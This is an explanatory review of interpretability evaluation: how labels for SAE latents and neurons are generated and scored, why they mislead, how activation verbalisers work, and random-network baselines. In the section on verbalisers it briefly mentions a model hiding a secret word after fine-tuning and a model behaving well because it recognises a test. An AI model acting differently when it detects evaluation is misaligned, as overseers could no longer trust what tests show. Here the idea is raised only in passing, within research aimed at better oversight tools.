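In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built a similar pipeline for SAE latents. They ran the model and its SAE on 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, they picked 40 passages of 32 tokens, marked the active tokens and listed their activation strengths. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote a short description based on the passages. The prompt instructed it not to list several possible interpretations and allowed it to leave out uninformative examples. These instructions favour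 a single concept, even for a latent that responds to several things.

The choice of text affects which latents can be labeled. In one dictionary of 131,000 latents, 15% were never active on the web sample, so the pipeline had no examples from which to describe them. On text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% were never active.

### How a label gets a score

Bills and colleagues also introduced the standard method for scoring labels, called simulation. A language model uses the label to predict how active the neuron is on each token of a passage, on a scale from 0 to 10, without access to the real activations. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The usual test set has ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. OpenAI, where the team worked, reports that the vast majority of labels scored poorly, but that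 over 1,000 neurons had a label that scored at least 0.8.

Paulo and colleagues proposed tests that need less compute because they require only yes-or-no answers. In detection, a model reads the label and several whole passages and predicts which ones activate the latent. In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens marked, and the model decides whether they fit the label. To compare labelling methods, they used 100 passages that activated the latent, drawn evenly from ten levels of strength, and 100 that did not. Random labels scored about 0.51 on both tests, while the median for real labels was 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Fuzzing agreed best with human ratings of 81 labels, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

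The same label can score well on one test and badly on another. A label about verbs that link a subject to additional information scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scoring model could match a marked "is" to the label. It scored 0.43 on detection, because such verbs occur in all sorts of passages and the label did not narrow down which passages activated the latent. A label for web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, where the model had to predict which parts of the address activated the latent.

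A label can also score well while being far too broad. Suppose a latent is active only on indemnity clauses, which appear in 1 of every 1,000 passages, and its label is "legal clauses", which fits 20 of every 1,000. In a detection test with 100 active passages and 100 random inactive ones, the scoring model predicts activation on all the active passages and about two of the inactive ones, so its accuracy is 99%. But across the whole corpus, only 1 in 20 passages that fit the label activates the latent.

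Other labels fit only the strongest activations. A label that fits only the strongest tenth scores 100% on a test that uses only those passages. On a test with all ten levels of strength, it matches 10 of the 100 active passages and none of the 100 inactive ones, so its accuracy falls to 55%. Paulo and colleagues give two real cases in which the label depended on which passages the describing model was given.

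| Passages shown | Label, abridged | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | A buffer that separates or protects things | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| All strengths | Buffers, zones and cushions, or "buff" and "Buffy" | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Strongest | Food, often leftovers | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| All strengths | Tokens near words for possession or quantity | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The passages that activated the "buffer" latent most strongly omitted some of what it responds to, including words that merely look similar. For the food latent, the weaker passages obscured a pattern that was clear in the strongest ones. Sampling passages from all activation strengths gave higher scores on average, but it did not work better for every latent.

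### One neuron, several meanings

A label can also depend on the corpus. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Among questions from Quora, these sentences were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Any one of these lists would have supported a confident label.

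To find out how common this was, the team took 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text and online novels. They represented each sentence as one vector from BERT's last layer. They then made sets of ten sentences, which were either the top ten for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten random sentences. Two annotators looked for patterns in each set. They knew which collection the set came from but not whether its sentences were top-ranked or random.

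| Ten sentences shown | Both found a pattern | Only one found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 38% |

Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, so a clear pattern in the sentences that activate a direction most strongly doesn't show that the direction is special to the network. The patterns also changed with the collection the sentences came from, and the annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

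Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the layout of BERT's activations. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest out in almost any direction tend to resemble one another. The four collections also occupy different regions, so a different cluster lies furthest out in each. Annotators contributed too, with one reporting 1.6 patterns per set on average and another only 0.56.

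Some directions did have a more general meaning. The team checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single dataset, this was true of 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It was true in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, a small share but far more than chance would produce. The experiment used whole-sentence vectors from one older model, so its figures do not carry over directly to SAE latents, but the team's advice to test a label on several datasets does.

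### Testing labels for errors and effects

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the GPT-4 labels that had scored at least 0.8 (about 1,700 by their count). They looked for false positives by having another model list words and phrases that a label covers, putting these into sentences and checking whether the neuron was active. To look for false negatives, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether the label covered it.

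On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the text its label covered, and the label covered 50% of the text that activated the neuron. The F1 score combining the two was 0.56, compared with zero for labels assigned to random neurons. The labels were therefore informative but unreliable. For example, the neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on a sentence about Thursday, and it was also active on a sentence about Philadelphia. Within this top group, a label's simulation score did not predict its F1 score (the correlation was −0.1).

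Huang and colleagues explain the gap with a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of that label is wrong. The simulation test reveals the error only if "2001" turns up in the test passages. If it occurs in 0.1% of the corpus, the chance that at least one of the five random passages contains it is

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.5%

and the label will nearly always get a perfect score.

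They then tested whether the labels identify neurons that affect the output. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons represent the year, replacing their values with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ran these swaps, called interchange interventions, on tasks involving numbers, verbs, times and places, using the GPT-4 labels to choose which neurons to swap. On most tasks this worked no better than choosing neurons at random, although labels about numbers did somewhat better. They found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the behaviour as predicted.

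Part of the failure comes from the choice of unit, because GPT-2 XL spreads these concepts over hundreds of neurons. The labels also contributed, since the swaps worked much better when the team instead chose neurons whose activity correlated with the relevant words. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect.

A label based on the inputs that activate a latent can also miss the latent's effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that made the model generate words about reputation, though no simple description fitted the passages that activated it. They therefore added an intervention score, which measures how much easier it is to predict a label from text the model generates while the latent is artificially active. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores.

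### Labels that many latents share

Even an accurate label may not distinguish one latent from another. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) analysed 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that researchers had labelled by hand. The researchers had used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the latents shared a label with at least one other. They had labelled 101 latents "plural nouns". Their notes recorded differences between some of these, such as being active in algebra or in several languages, but the short label omitted them.

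McCann measures the loss in bits. Picking out one of N latents takes log₂ N bits, and a label a shared by n_a latents leaves log₂ n_a bits undetermined. On average, a label therefore provides

I = log₂ N − Σ_a (n_a / N) log₂ n_a

For this collection, that is 9.50 − 2.85 = 6.65 bits. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven latents.

These figures probably overstate the problem for a typical dictionary. The collection comes from a study of circuits, and many of its labels concern singular and plural, so its latents are unusually alike. It also pools two models and many layers, so several latents for plural nouns may be expected. McCann expects labels written by language models to collide even more but did not test this. Such labels are often whole sentences, however, so exact repeats may be rarer.

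The usual scores cannot detect collisions, because they test each latent separately. McCann proposes comparing each latent with others that activate similarly. A scoring model would read a latent's label and two passages, one that activates only that latent and one that activates only a similar one, and choose the passage that fits the label better. A label that fits both latents equally well would score about 0.5. McCann has not yet run this test on real labels.

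The formula also shows how a describer's vocabulary limits what it can report. With k different labels, I cannot exceed log₂ k. If a describer used 10,000 phrases for a dictionary of 131,072 latents, each phrase would have to cover 13 latents on average, however accurate the phrases were. Longer descriptions ease this limit but don't remove the dependence on existing words. OpenAI notes that a neuron might represent a concept that people have no word for. A describer would then have to use the nearest familiar phrase, and the result would look like any other label. (Some researchers have proposed coining new words for such concepts.)

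Ordinary language is also vague, and the vaguer a label is, the harder it is to prove wrong. More than 30% of the GPT-4 labels contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". Huang and colleagues point out that "related food items" could mean Italian food, pizza ingredients or both.

### Models that put activations into words

A newer approach skips the list of passages. A language model called a verbaliser receives an activation from the target model as part of its input and describes it or answers questions about it. The answer may include knowledge that comes from the verbaliser rather than the activation. For example, if the activation shows only that the text mentioned the United States, the verbaliser can add that the currency is the dollar.

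*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests two methods for describing a model's activations in words. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a prompt without further training, while LIT trains the verbaliser, the model that produces the description, on questions and answers about activations. On a standard set of factual questions about Llama 3.1 8B's activations, LIT averaged 64% and Patchscopes 38%. The same model also averaged 64% when it received only the original text, so success on this benchmark is not evidence that a verbaliser has read anything beyond the input.

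A stricter test used a target model trained on biographies of invented people, which the verbaliser never saw. The table gives accuracy on each person's country of origin.

| Invented people | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details fit the associations of the name | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Same details, shuffled between people | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Invented names and invented details | 0% | 0% | 0% |

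The verbalisers seem to have reached 72% by guessing from the names rather than by reading what the target had learned. When the target had learned biographies with shuffled details, their answers matched the original details better than the shuffled ones.

The team also ran the reverse test, training the verbaliser on invented people the target had never encountered. LIT's answers matched the biographies 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question, although the target's activations could not have contained these facts. The lower figures may be due to chance, because each question had at most ten possible answers.

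The zeros in the table may also have occurred because the activations did not contain the details in a readable form. In a related experiment, a linear probe trained on the target's activations recovered such details only 18% to 38% of the time. So the study clearly shows that verbalisers fill gaps from their own knowledge, but it is weaker evidence that they ignore information available to them.

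Later methods change the training. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes verbalisers trained on a wider range of tasks, such as predicting the text before or after an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces natural language autoencoders, in which one model turns an activation into text and a second turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed activation is close to the original, so the text has to carry information about the activation.

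A false statement in the description could still help the second model, which only has to learn which activations go with which words. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) notes that training starts from descriptions written by another model, so the words also have a source outside the target model. The descriptions are difficult to check. If the input text is a baking recipe and the description mentions dogs, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* calls the description implausible but not false, since nobody can rule out that the activation involves dogs.

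Different verbalisers also produce different descriptions of the same activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions from an activation oracle and a natural language autoencoder shared only a minority of concepts. Both descriptions could be correct but incomplete, but the concepts a researcher reads still depend heavily on the choice of verbaliser.

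Some proposed improvements to verbalisers bring back choices that these tools were supposed to avoid. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) tested whether oracles could recover a secret word that fine-tuning had hidden in a model. The oracles were most accurate, and their confidence most informative, when they scored a list of candidate answers. Someone has to write that list, just as someone has to choose a probe's labels. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reconstructs the source text from the activation and has a separate model answer questions about it. A reader can inspect the reconstruction, but it mainly shows what the target model read, and the answers still draw on the second model's knowledge.

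*Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* tested whether interpretability tools help predict a model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript of a model behaving oddly and predicted whether a particular change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Access to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or labelled SAE latents did not improve its predictions. The tools usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, both already visible in the transcript, but almost never described the causal link between them.

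All three tools had helped in earlier exercises on specially fine-tuned models. One of the researchers argues that they are most likely to be useful when changing the prompt can't provide the answer, for instance when a model behaves well because it has recognised a test. That is reasonable, but the tools' results are hard to check in those cases for the same reason.

### The label as a hypothesis

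Defenders of automated interpretation can accept most of these findings. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, call a feature description "a hypothesis about its behavior". On this view, the failures above are cases where testing worked as intended. In their scheme, a label has weak support if it rests only on selected examples, stronger support if it predicts the latent's activity on unseen text, and the strongest support if it survives counterexamples and distinguishes the latent from similar ones.

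Researchers can also use failed tests to write better labels. OpenAI raised its scores by having GPT-4 think of counterexamples and revise each label after seeing how the neuron responded to them. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the describing model ten documents that activate a latent and ten that do not, and asks for a property found only in the first group. McCann credits Ma and colleagues (2025) with a test that uses inactive passages close in meaning to the active ones. In the indemnity example, such a test would include other legal clauses, and the label "legal clauses" would fail it.

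Held-out text can refute a claim about when a latent is active, but not a claim about what the latent does. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) classifies label scores as evidence of association, which does not confirm a causal role. It adds that even interventions cannot determine a feature's meaning precisely, because several meanings may fit the same results.

Treating labels as hypotheses is sound, but few labels have been through tests this strict, and people often use them as if they had. Testing can also only rule out explanations that a person or a model has put into words. A good score also needs a baseline for comparison, since McCann cites work in which labels scored about as well on networks with random weights as on trained ones.

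## Untrained networks as a baseline

A score for a probe or a label means little unless we know what score the same analysis would give when there is nothing to find. Researchers can estimate this by repeating the whole analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights. Any result that remains must come from the input data, the architecture or the method, because the network has had no training. A control task, by contrast, randomises the labels and leaves the network unchanged.

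### Saliency maps that ignore the model

This check became well known through work on image classifiers. A saliency map shows how much each pixel of an image matters to the classifier's decision. The simplest kind is the gradient. If x is the image and S(x) is the classifier's score for a class, the map is

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

so a pixel stands out if a small change to it would change the score a lot. Guided backpropagation computes the same gradient but sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network. Other methods, such as integrated gradients, roughly multiply the gradient by the pixel values.

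In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of the Inception v3 classifier with random ones in 17 stages, starting at the output, and recomputed the saliency maps after each stage. The gradient maps changed substantially, but the guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, even when no learned weights remained. Someone using guided backpropagation to debug a classifier would therefore see much the same picture whatever the classifier had learned.

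With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomization, but the rank correlation between the signed values and those of the original map fell to zero almost immediately. The method multiplies the image by gradients, and multiplying an image by random numbers gives a noisy copy in which a viewer can still see the bird. Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, which uses no model, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. The edges often coincide with the object in the photograph, so a viewer who expects the classifier to rely on the object may take them as confirmation.

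The outcome of this check also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on images with two objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation passed these tests because its maps for a trained model highlighted the relevant object and looked different from those for a random model. In a photograph of a single bird, a map that depends on the model may look the same as one that only traces edges. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports part of the original result, reporting that every method that leaves the gradient unmodified responded to random weights.

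### Probes on untrained encoders

Probes can also do well on untrained networks. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained MLP probes on LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word. The tasks were part-of-speech tagging, with 45 tags, and supertagging, which uses 1,327 tags to describe how each word combines with its neighbours. The table gives probe accuracy on the first layer of an untrained LSTM and of an LSTM language model trained on 63 million sentences. The baseline gives each word its most common tag.

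| Task | Share of labelled data used | Most common tag | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9% | 93.7% | 96.7% |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6% | 90.5% | 96.0% |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |
| Supertagging | 100% | 71.6% | 85.4% | 93.0% |
| Supertagging | 10% | 68.3% | 77.0% | 90.1% |
| Supertagging | 1% | 62.3% | 60.9% | 83.9% |

Training the network raised the probe's part-of-speech accuracy by only 3 points when the probe was trained on all the labelled data, but by 20 points when it was trained on 1% of the data. A researcher could therefore report that training the same network had a small or a large effect, depending on how much data the probe received.

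Zhang and Bowman suspected that the untrained network preserves the identity of nearby words, and that a probe with enough data memorises which word combinations go with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from the activation. These probes did better on the untrained networks than on any trained one. The trained networks kept less information about neighbouring words but still gave better tagging results, which is good evidence that training taught them something about syntax.

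Researchers had reported that the first layer of translation models is better for part-of-speech tagging than the second. Zhang and Bowman also found this order in untrained networks (93.7% for the first layer and 90.5% for the second), so it may come from the architecture rather than from learning to translate.

An "untrained" network can still contain trained parts. *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) tested sentence encoders on ten properties, such as sentence length and the tense of the main verb. Its untrained encoders had random weights but used word vectors already trained on text. According to Zhang and Bowman, these encoders beat many trained ones on several tasks, including identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence contained.

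Some of the tasks hardly need an encoder. Conneau and colleagues found that averaging a sentence's word vectors worked very well for predicting the tense of its main verb. In 95.2% of their test sentences, that tense was also the most common one in the sentence, so a probe could succeed without information about which verb was the main one. Even a classifier that used only word counts reached 77.7% accuracy, against 50% for chance, although none of the main verbs in the test sentences had appeared in its training data.

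### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the check to sparse autoencoders. The paper used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each. The versions differ in their embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) and their remaining weights.

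| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Learned | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned ones |
| Re-randomised throughout | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned ones | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned ones |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
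| Noise control | New random numbers every time a token occurs | Learned |

For each version, they trained TopK SAEs on 100 million tokens of web text, with 32 active latents per input and 64 times as many latents as the activation has entries. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a label for each and scored it by fuzzing, which means judging whether marked tokens fit the label. The scores are AUROC values, so guessing gives 0.5.

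On the largest model, the curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Scores rose with model size for every version except the noise control. The randomised versions scored relatively low on the smallest model, but their gap with the trained version narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues suggest that latents in larger SAEs are more specific and so easier to describe.

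Reconstruction measures also tended to be closer between the trained and randomised versions than between either and the noise control. The pattern held in smaller follow-up experiments with a billion training tokens and with different dictionary sizes and sparsity levels. In one, a tiny SAE with only four active latents per input was clearly worse at reconstructing the activations of a 1-billion-parameter model, but its labels scored about as well as those of the other SAEs. So the label scores did not reveal the SAE's poor reconstruction or the absence of training.

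The noise control helps explain the high scores. Its only difference from the trained model is that a token never has the same vector twice, and this change reduced the scores to chance. In the randomised models each token still has a fixed vector, so an SAE can learn a latent for a particular token, and a label such as "the word 'papers'" will predict well when that latent activates.

The printed examples also show that a label can score highly even when it doesn't fit the text. One latent in a randomised model was active on the end of "undaunted", "vaunted" and "headhunted". Its label described the token "ol", which appears in none of these words, but scored 0.926.

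In the version published at ICLR 2026, Heap and colleagues call such metrics "useful but insufficient proxies" and recommend random baselines as a routine check. They do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. They tested one family of models with one labelling model and compared averages, so their result does not show that any particular latent of a trained model is an artefact.

### Token entropy

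The latents of trained and random models did differ in how closely they were tied to single tokens. Heap and colleagues took the passages on which each latent was most active and calculated the share p_t of its total activation that fell on each distinct token t. The entropy of these shares is

H = −Σ_t p_t log p_t

A latent that is active only on "tasks" has p = 1 for that token and an entropy of zero. Entropy rises as a latent's activation is spread more evenly over different tokens.

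In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random versions it tended to be lower, and the latents did not become more complex with depth. In the noise control it was high throughout, because the latents were active on all sorts of unrelated tokens. Heap and colleagues list scores for two randomly chosen latents per layer of the largest model. The table gives their averages for the first five layers studied. The random model here is the version that kept its embeddings. (The entropies are evidently rescaled, since all of them are below 1.)

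| Layer | Trained: entropy | Trained: fuzzing | Random: entropy | Random: fuzzing | Noise: entropy | Noise: fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.48 |

Two latents per layer are far too few to compare the models' average scores, but they illustrate how the kinds of latents differ. At layer 16 of the random model, a latent active on the word "record" had an entropy of 0.001 and a fuzzing score of 0.969. At layer 20 of the trained model, a latent for parts of surnames, active on "Dunham", "Jolie" and "Colman", had an entropy of 0.639 and still scored 0.900. Across the full sample, only the trained model had latents with both high entropy and a high score.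 In the random models, latents that were active on more varied tokens generally had worse labels.

Heap and colleagues use entropy as a rough sign of how abstract a latent is, but acknowledge that it does not measure abstractness directly. The noise control has high entropy without any meaningful latents, so entropy is informative only together with a good label score. Entropy can also miss abstract latents. A latent that was active only on "bank" when it referred to a river would have zero entropy, even though recognising that sense requires context.

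### Why a random network can look interpretable

Heap and colleagues consider two explanations. One is that text already has the sparse structure that SAEs look for and random networks preserve it. Suppose an input vector x is a sum of a few directions from a large set, with the directions as the columns of a matrix D, their strengths in a sparse vector z, and some noise ε:

x = Dz + ε

Multiplying x by any matrix W gives

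Wx = (WD)z + Wε

Wx is still a sum of a few directions with the same strengths z, but the directions are different. An SAE trained on Wx could therefore find much the same structure as one trained on x, even if W is random. A real network also contains non-linear steps, so this argument covers only part of its computation.

The other explanation is that random networks create or strengthen such structure. To test this, the team generated artificial data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and passed it through a small random MLP. For comparison, they also passed Gaussian noise, which has no sparse structure, through the MLP. Before the MLP, SAEs needed far fewer active latents to describe the artificial data than the noise. After the MLP, the difference was much smaller, which suggests that a random MLP makes even noise look fairly sparse. Passing real word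 vectors through a random MLP also made them easier to describe sparsely.

Both effects may contribute, and the experiments don't show which matters more in a transformer. Under either explanation, an SAE on a random network can be describing something real. For example, a latent for "record" does detect that word, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned it.

### Where training makes a clear difference

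Random networks do not always match trained ones. According to Heap and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that label scores differed clearly between trained and random single-layer transformers. This fits the wider gap between trained and random networks in the smallest Pythia models. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the stable latents in GPT-2 largely disappeared when they randomised the model's weights.

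In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Othello-GPT and on a network of the same design that had learned chess from 16 million human games. They used the rules of the games to list in advance what a good dictionary should contain. For chess, one list had an entry for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, such as "there is a knight on f3", for 768 entries in all. Another covered strategic situations, such as a pinned piece.

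Their coverage measure finds the latent that best detects each property g on the list G, and averages the results:

Coverage = (1/|G|) Σ_g max_j F1(latent j, g)

A latent counts as active when its activation exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum. A second measure tests whether someone could reconstruct the board from the latents. It selects latents that indicate a property of the board with at least 95% precision in 1,000 games, then uses them to fill in the boards of 1,000 other games.

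According to Heap and colleagues, SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from a trained chess network than from one with random weights. They suggest their own result differs because useful concepts in language tend to be rare, which suits a sparse method, while useful chess concepts, such as knight forks, need not be rare.

The difference in results may be due as much to the measures as to the data. In a fuzzing test, any label that fits the latent counts, so a latent for a single token can score very well. The chess measures test for a target specified in advance, the state of the board, and no single move in a transcript shows where all the pieces are. To represent the board, a network has to combine many moves according to the rules, which a random network hasn't been trained to do.

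This advantage depends on the researcher's list. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are "sensitive to researcher preconceptions". Their list for Othello, for instance, labels discs as black or white, but Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT represents the board in terms of "mine" and "yours". A latent that detected "my disc on d3" would score poorly for either colour. A low score can therefore mean that the SAE failed or that the list is wrong.

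### The dead salmon test

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found places in its brain where the signal seemed to respond to the emotional content. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, 1,000 tests on pure noise would give about 50 false positives.

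*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. The paper takes a BERT model with random weights, averages its activations over each of 300 IMDb film reviews, and tests whether the main directions of variation in those averages correlate with whether a review is positive or negative. Several correlations pass the 0.05 threshold, and a simple probe predicts the sentiment better than chance.

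The correlations would probably disappear after a standard correction for multiple tests, as the paper acknowledges. The probe result is harder to dismiss, because reviews that contain "awful" tend to be negative, and even a BERT with random weights gives "awful" a consistent starting vector. The probe may therefore have found real information about the words in the review, but that would not be evidence that BERT computes sentiment.

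For such cases, the paper proposes a formal test. A researcher chooses a measure T of how well an explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy, and calculates it for the trained network. The researcher then repeats the whole analysis on B randomised networks. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomised networks with T at least as high) / (B + 1)

The paper applies the test to three linear probes, with 100 randomised networks for each, so the lowest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

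- **Sentiment in BERT:** on 1,000 IMDb sentences, the probe beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer. No layer differed significantly from the randomised networks, although the later layers showed an upward trend.
- **Parts of speech in BERT:** on 500 sentences, only the middle layers did significantly better than the randomised networks, and the effects were much smaller than in the comparison with always guessing the most common tag.
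- **Locations of places in Pythia-160M:** the probe predicted latitude and longitude from place names. The random versions kept their learned embeddings. These embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, meaning that they explained 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and passing them through random layers lowered this to about 0.38. The trained model's last layers did better than the random ones by about 25 standard deviations.

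The figure of 25 standard deviations makes the result sound more impressive than it is. The standard deviation here measures the spread among the random networks, which can be so small that a modest gain equals many standard deviations. The paper describes the trained layers as only slightly better than the random baseline, so the gain in R² is more informative.

BERT did not beat the random networks on sentiment in a test of 1,000 sentences, but this does not show that it lacks information about sentiment. A larger sample or a different way of combining the activations might reveal a difference. The paper also warns that much of the information about parts of speech is already present in the word vectors and survives a pass through random layers, so the test measures only what the trained layers add.

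### Choosing what to randomise

The paper recommends several baselines, or null models. A researcher can randomise the whole network or a single block of layers, shuffle the labels, rotate the activations at random, or use a checkpoint from partway through training. Each baseline tests a different claim. Keeping the embeddings and randomising the rest, as in the experiment on places, shows what the later layers contribute. A partly trained checkpoint shows whether a property appeared early or late in training.

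The baseline has to disrupt whatever the claim is about, and a random rotation shows how this can go wrong. A rotation Q changes every activation h to Qh and preserves all lengths and angles. For any probe direction w,

w·h = (Qw)·(Qh)

so a linear probe can do exactly as well after the rotation as before. A rotation therefore cannot test whether a linear probe's result depends on training. But it scrambles the individual neurons, so it is a good test of a claim that a particular neuron has a special role. Bolukbasi and colleagues' random directions in BERT served a similar purpose, and looked as meaningful as the neurons.

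How the weights are randomised also matters. Heap and colleagues found that models with re-randomised weights resembled the trained model more closely than the untrained step 0 models did. Training changes the overall size of the weights, and re-randomising preserves the new size. Comparing the trained model only with step 0 would have mixed the effect of this change with the effect of what the model had learned.

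The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail, and a random baseline helps with only some of them. Estimation error covers variation between samples, seeds or settings, as well as failure to correct for many tests. Misspecification means even the best explanation of the chosen form fits poorly, as when a single direction has to represent days of the week that are arranged in a ring. Non-identifiability means several incompatible explanations fit equally well. A claim mismatch occurs when a researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another, for example by decoding a property and reporting that the network computes it.

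Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and null models catch many claim mismatches, but neither removes non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the deeper problem. Two incompatible explanations will both pass a null-model test if each fits the trained network much better than it fits any random network.

The paper defends a general statistical framework over fixing each method separately, on the grounds that many of the improvements so far, such as restricting a probe's capacity or adding random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced case by case. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. The computation required is a weak reason to leave out the baseline, because rotating activations or shuffling labels requires no retraining of the network, and 20 randomised networks are enough to reach a p-value just below 0.05.

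### What matching or beating the baseline means

When a trained network only matches the random one, it is often too strong to conclude that the finding is an artefact. Adebayo and colleagues note that an explanation that does not depend on the learned weights may still contain useful information about the architecture. A random network also preserves much of its input, so a probe may find the same property in both networks because both contain it. The trained network may still use that property in a way the random one does not, but only an intervention on the trained network could show this.

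Beating the baseline shows that training made a difference, but not that the researcher has described the difference correctly. In Othello-GPT, non-linear probes for black and white discs easily beat the random-network baseline, but the network turned out to represent the discs linearly as "mine" and "yours". Any label that is easy to calculate from what a network has learned can beat a random baseline in the same way.

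## Sparse autoencoders with randomly fixed parts

Researchers can also keep the trained network and randomise part of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). If an SAE with random directions scores as well as a normal one, a good score is not evidence that the normal SAE found the network's features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of SAEs on artificial data, where the right answer was known, and then this comparison on two language models.

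### Recovering known features

The artificial activations have 100 dimensions and are built from 3,200 features, each a random direction f_i of length one:

x = Σ_i b_i c_i f_i

Here b_i is 1 if feature i is active and 0 otherwise, and c_i is its strength, usually close to 1. About 20 features are active at once. In one version of the data, all features are equally common. In the other, which is closer to what researchers see in practice, the most common features appear in about 1 of every 16 activations and the rarest in about 1 of every 300,000. The SAEs had the right number of latents (3,200) and a target of 20 active at a time.

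Korznikov and colleagues measured reconstruction by explained variance. If x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x, this is

1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

A perfect SAE scores 1, and one that does no better than always giving the average activation scores 0. For recovery, they compared each true feature with the most similar direction in the dictionary:

recovery(f_i) = max_j cos(f_i, d_j)

They counted a feature as recovered if this value was above 0.8. The nearest of 3,200 random directions would typically reach only about 0.35.

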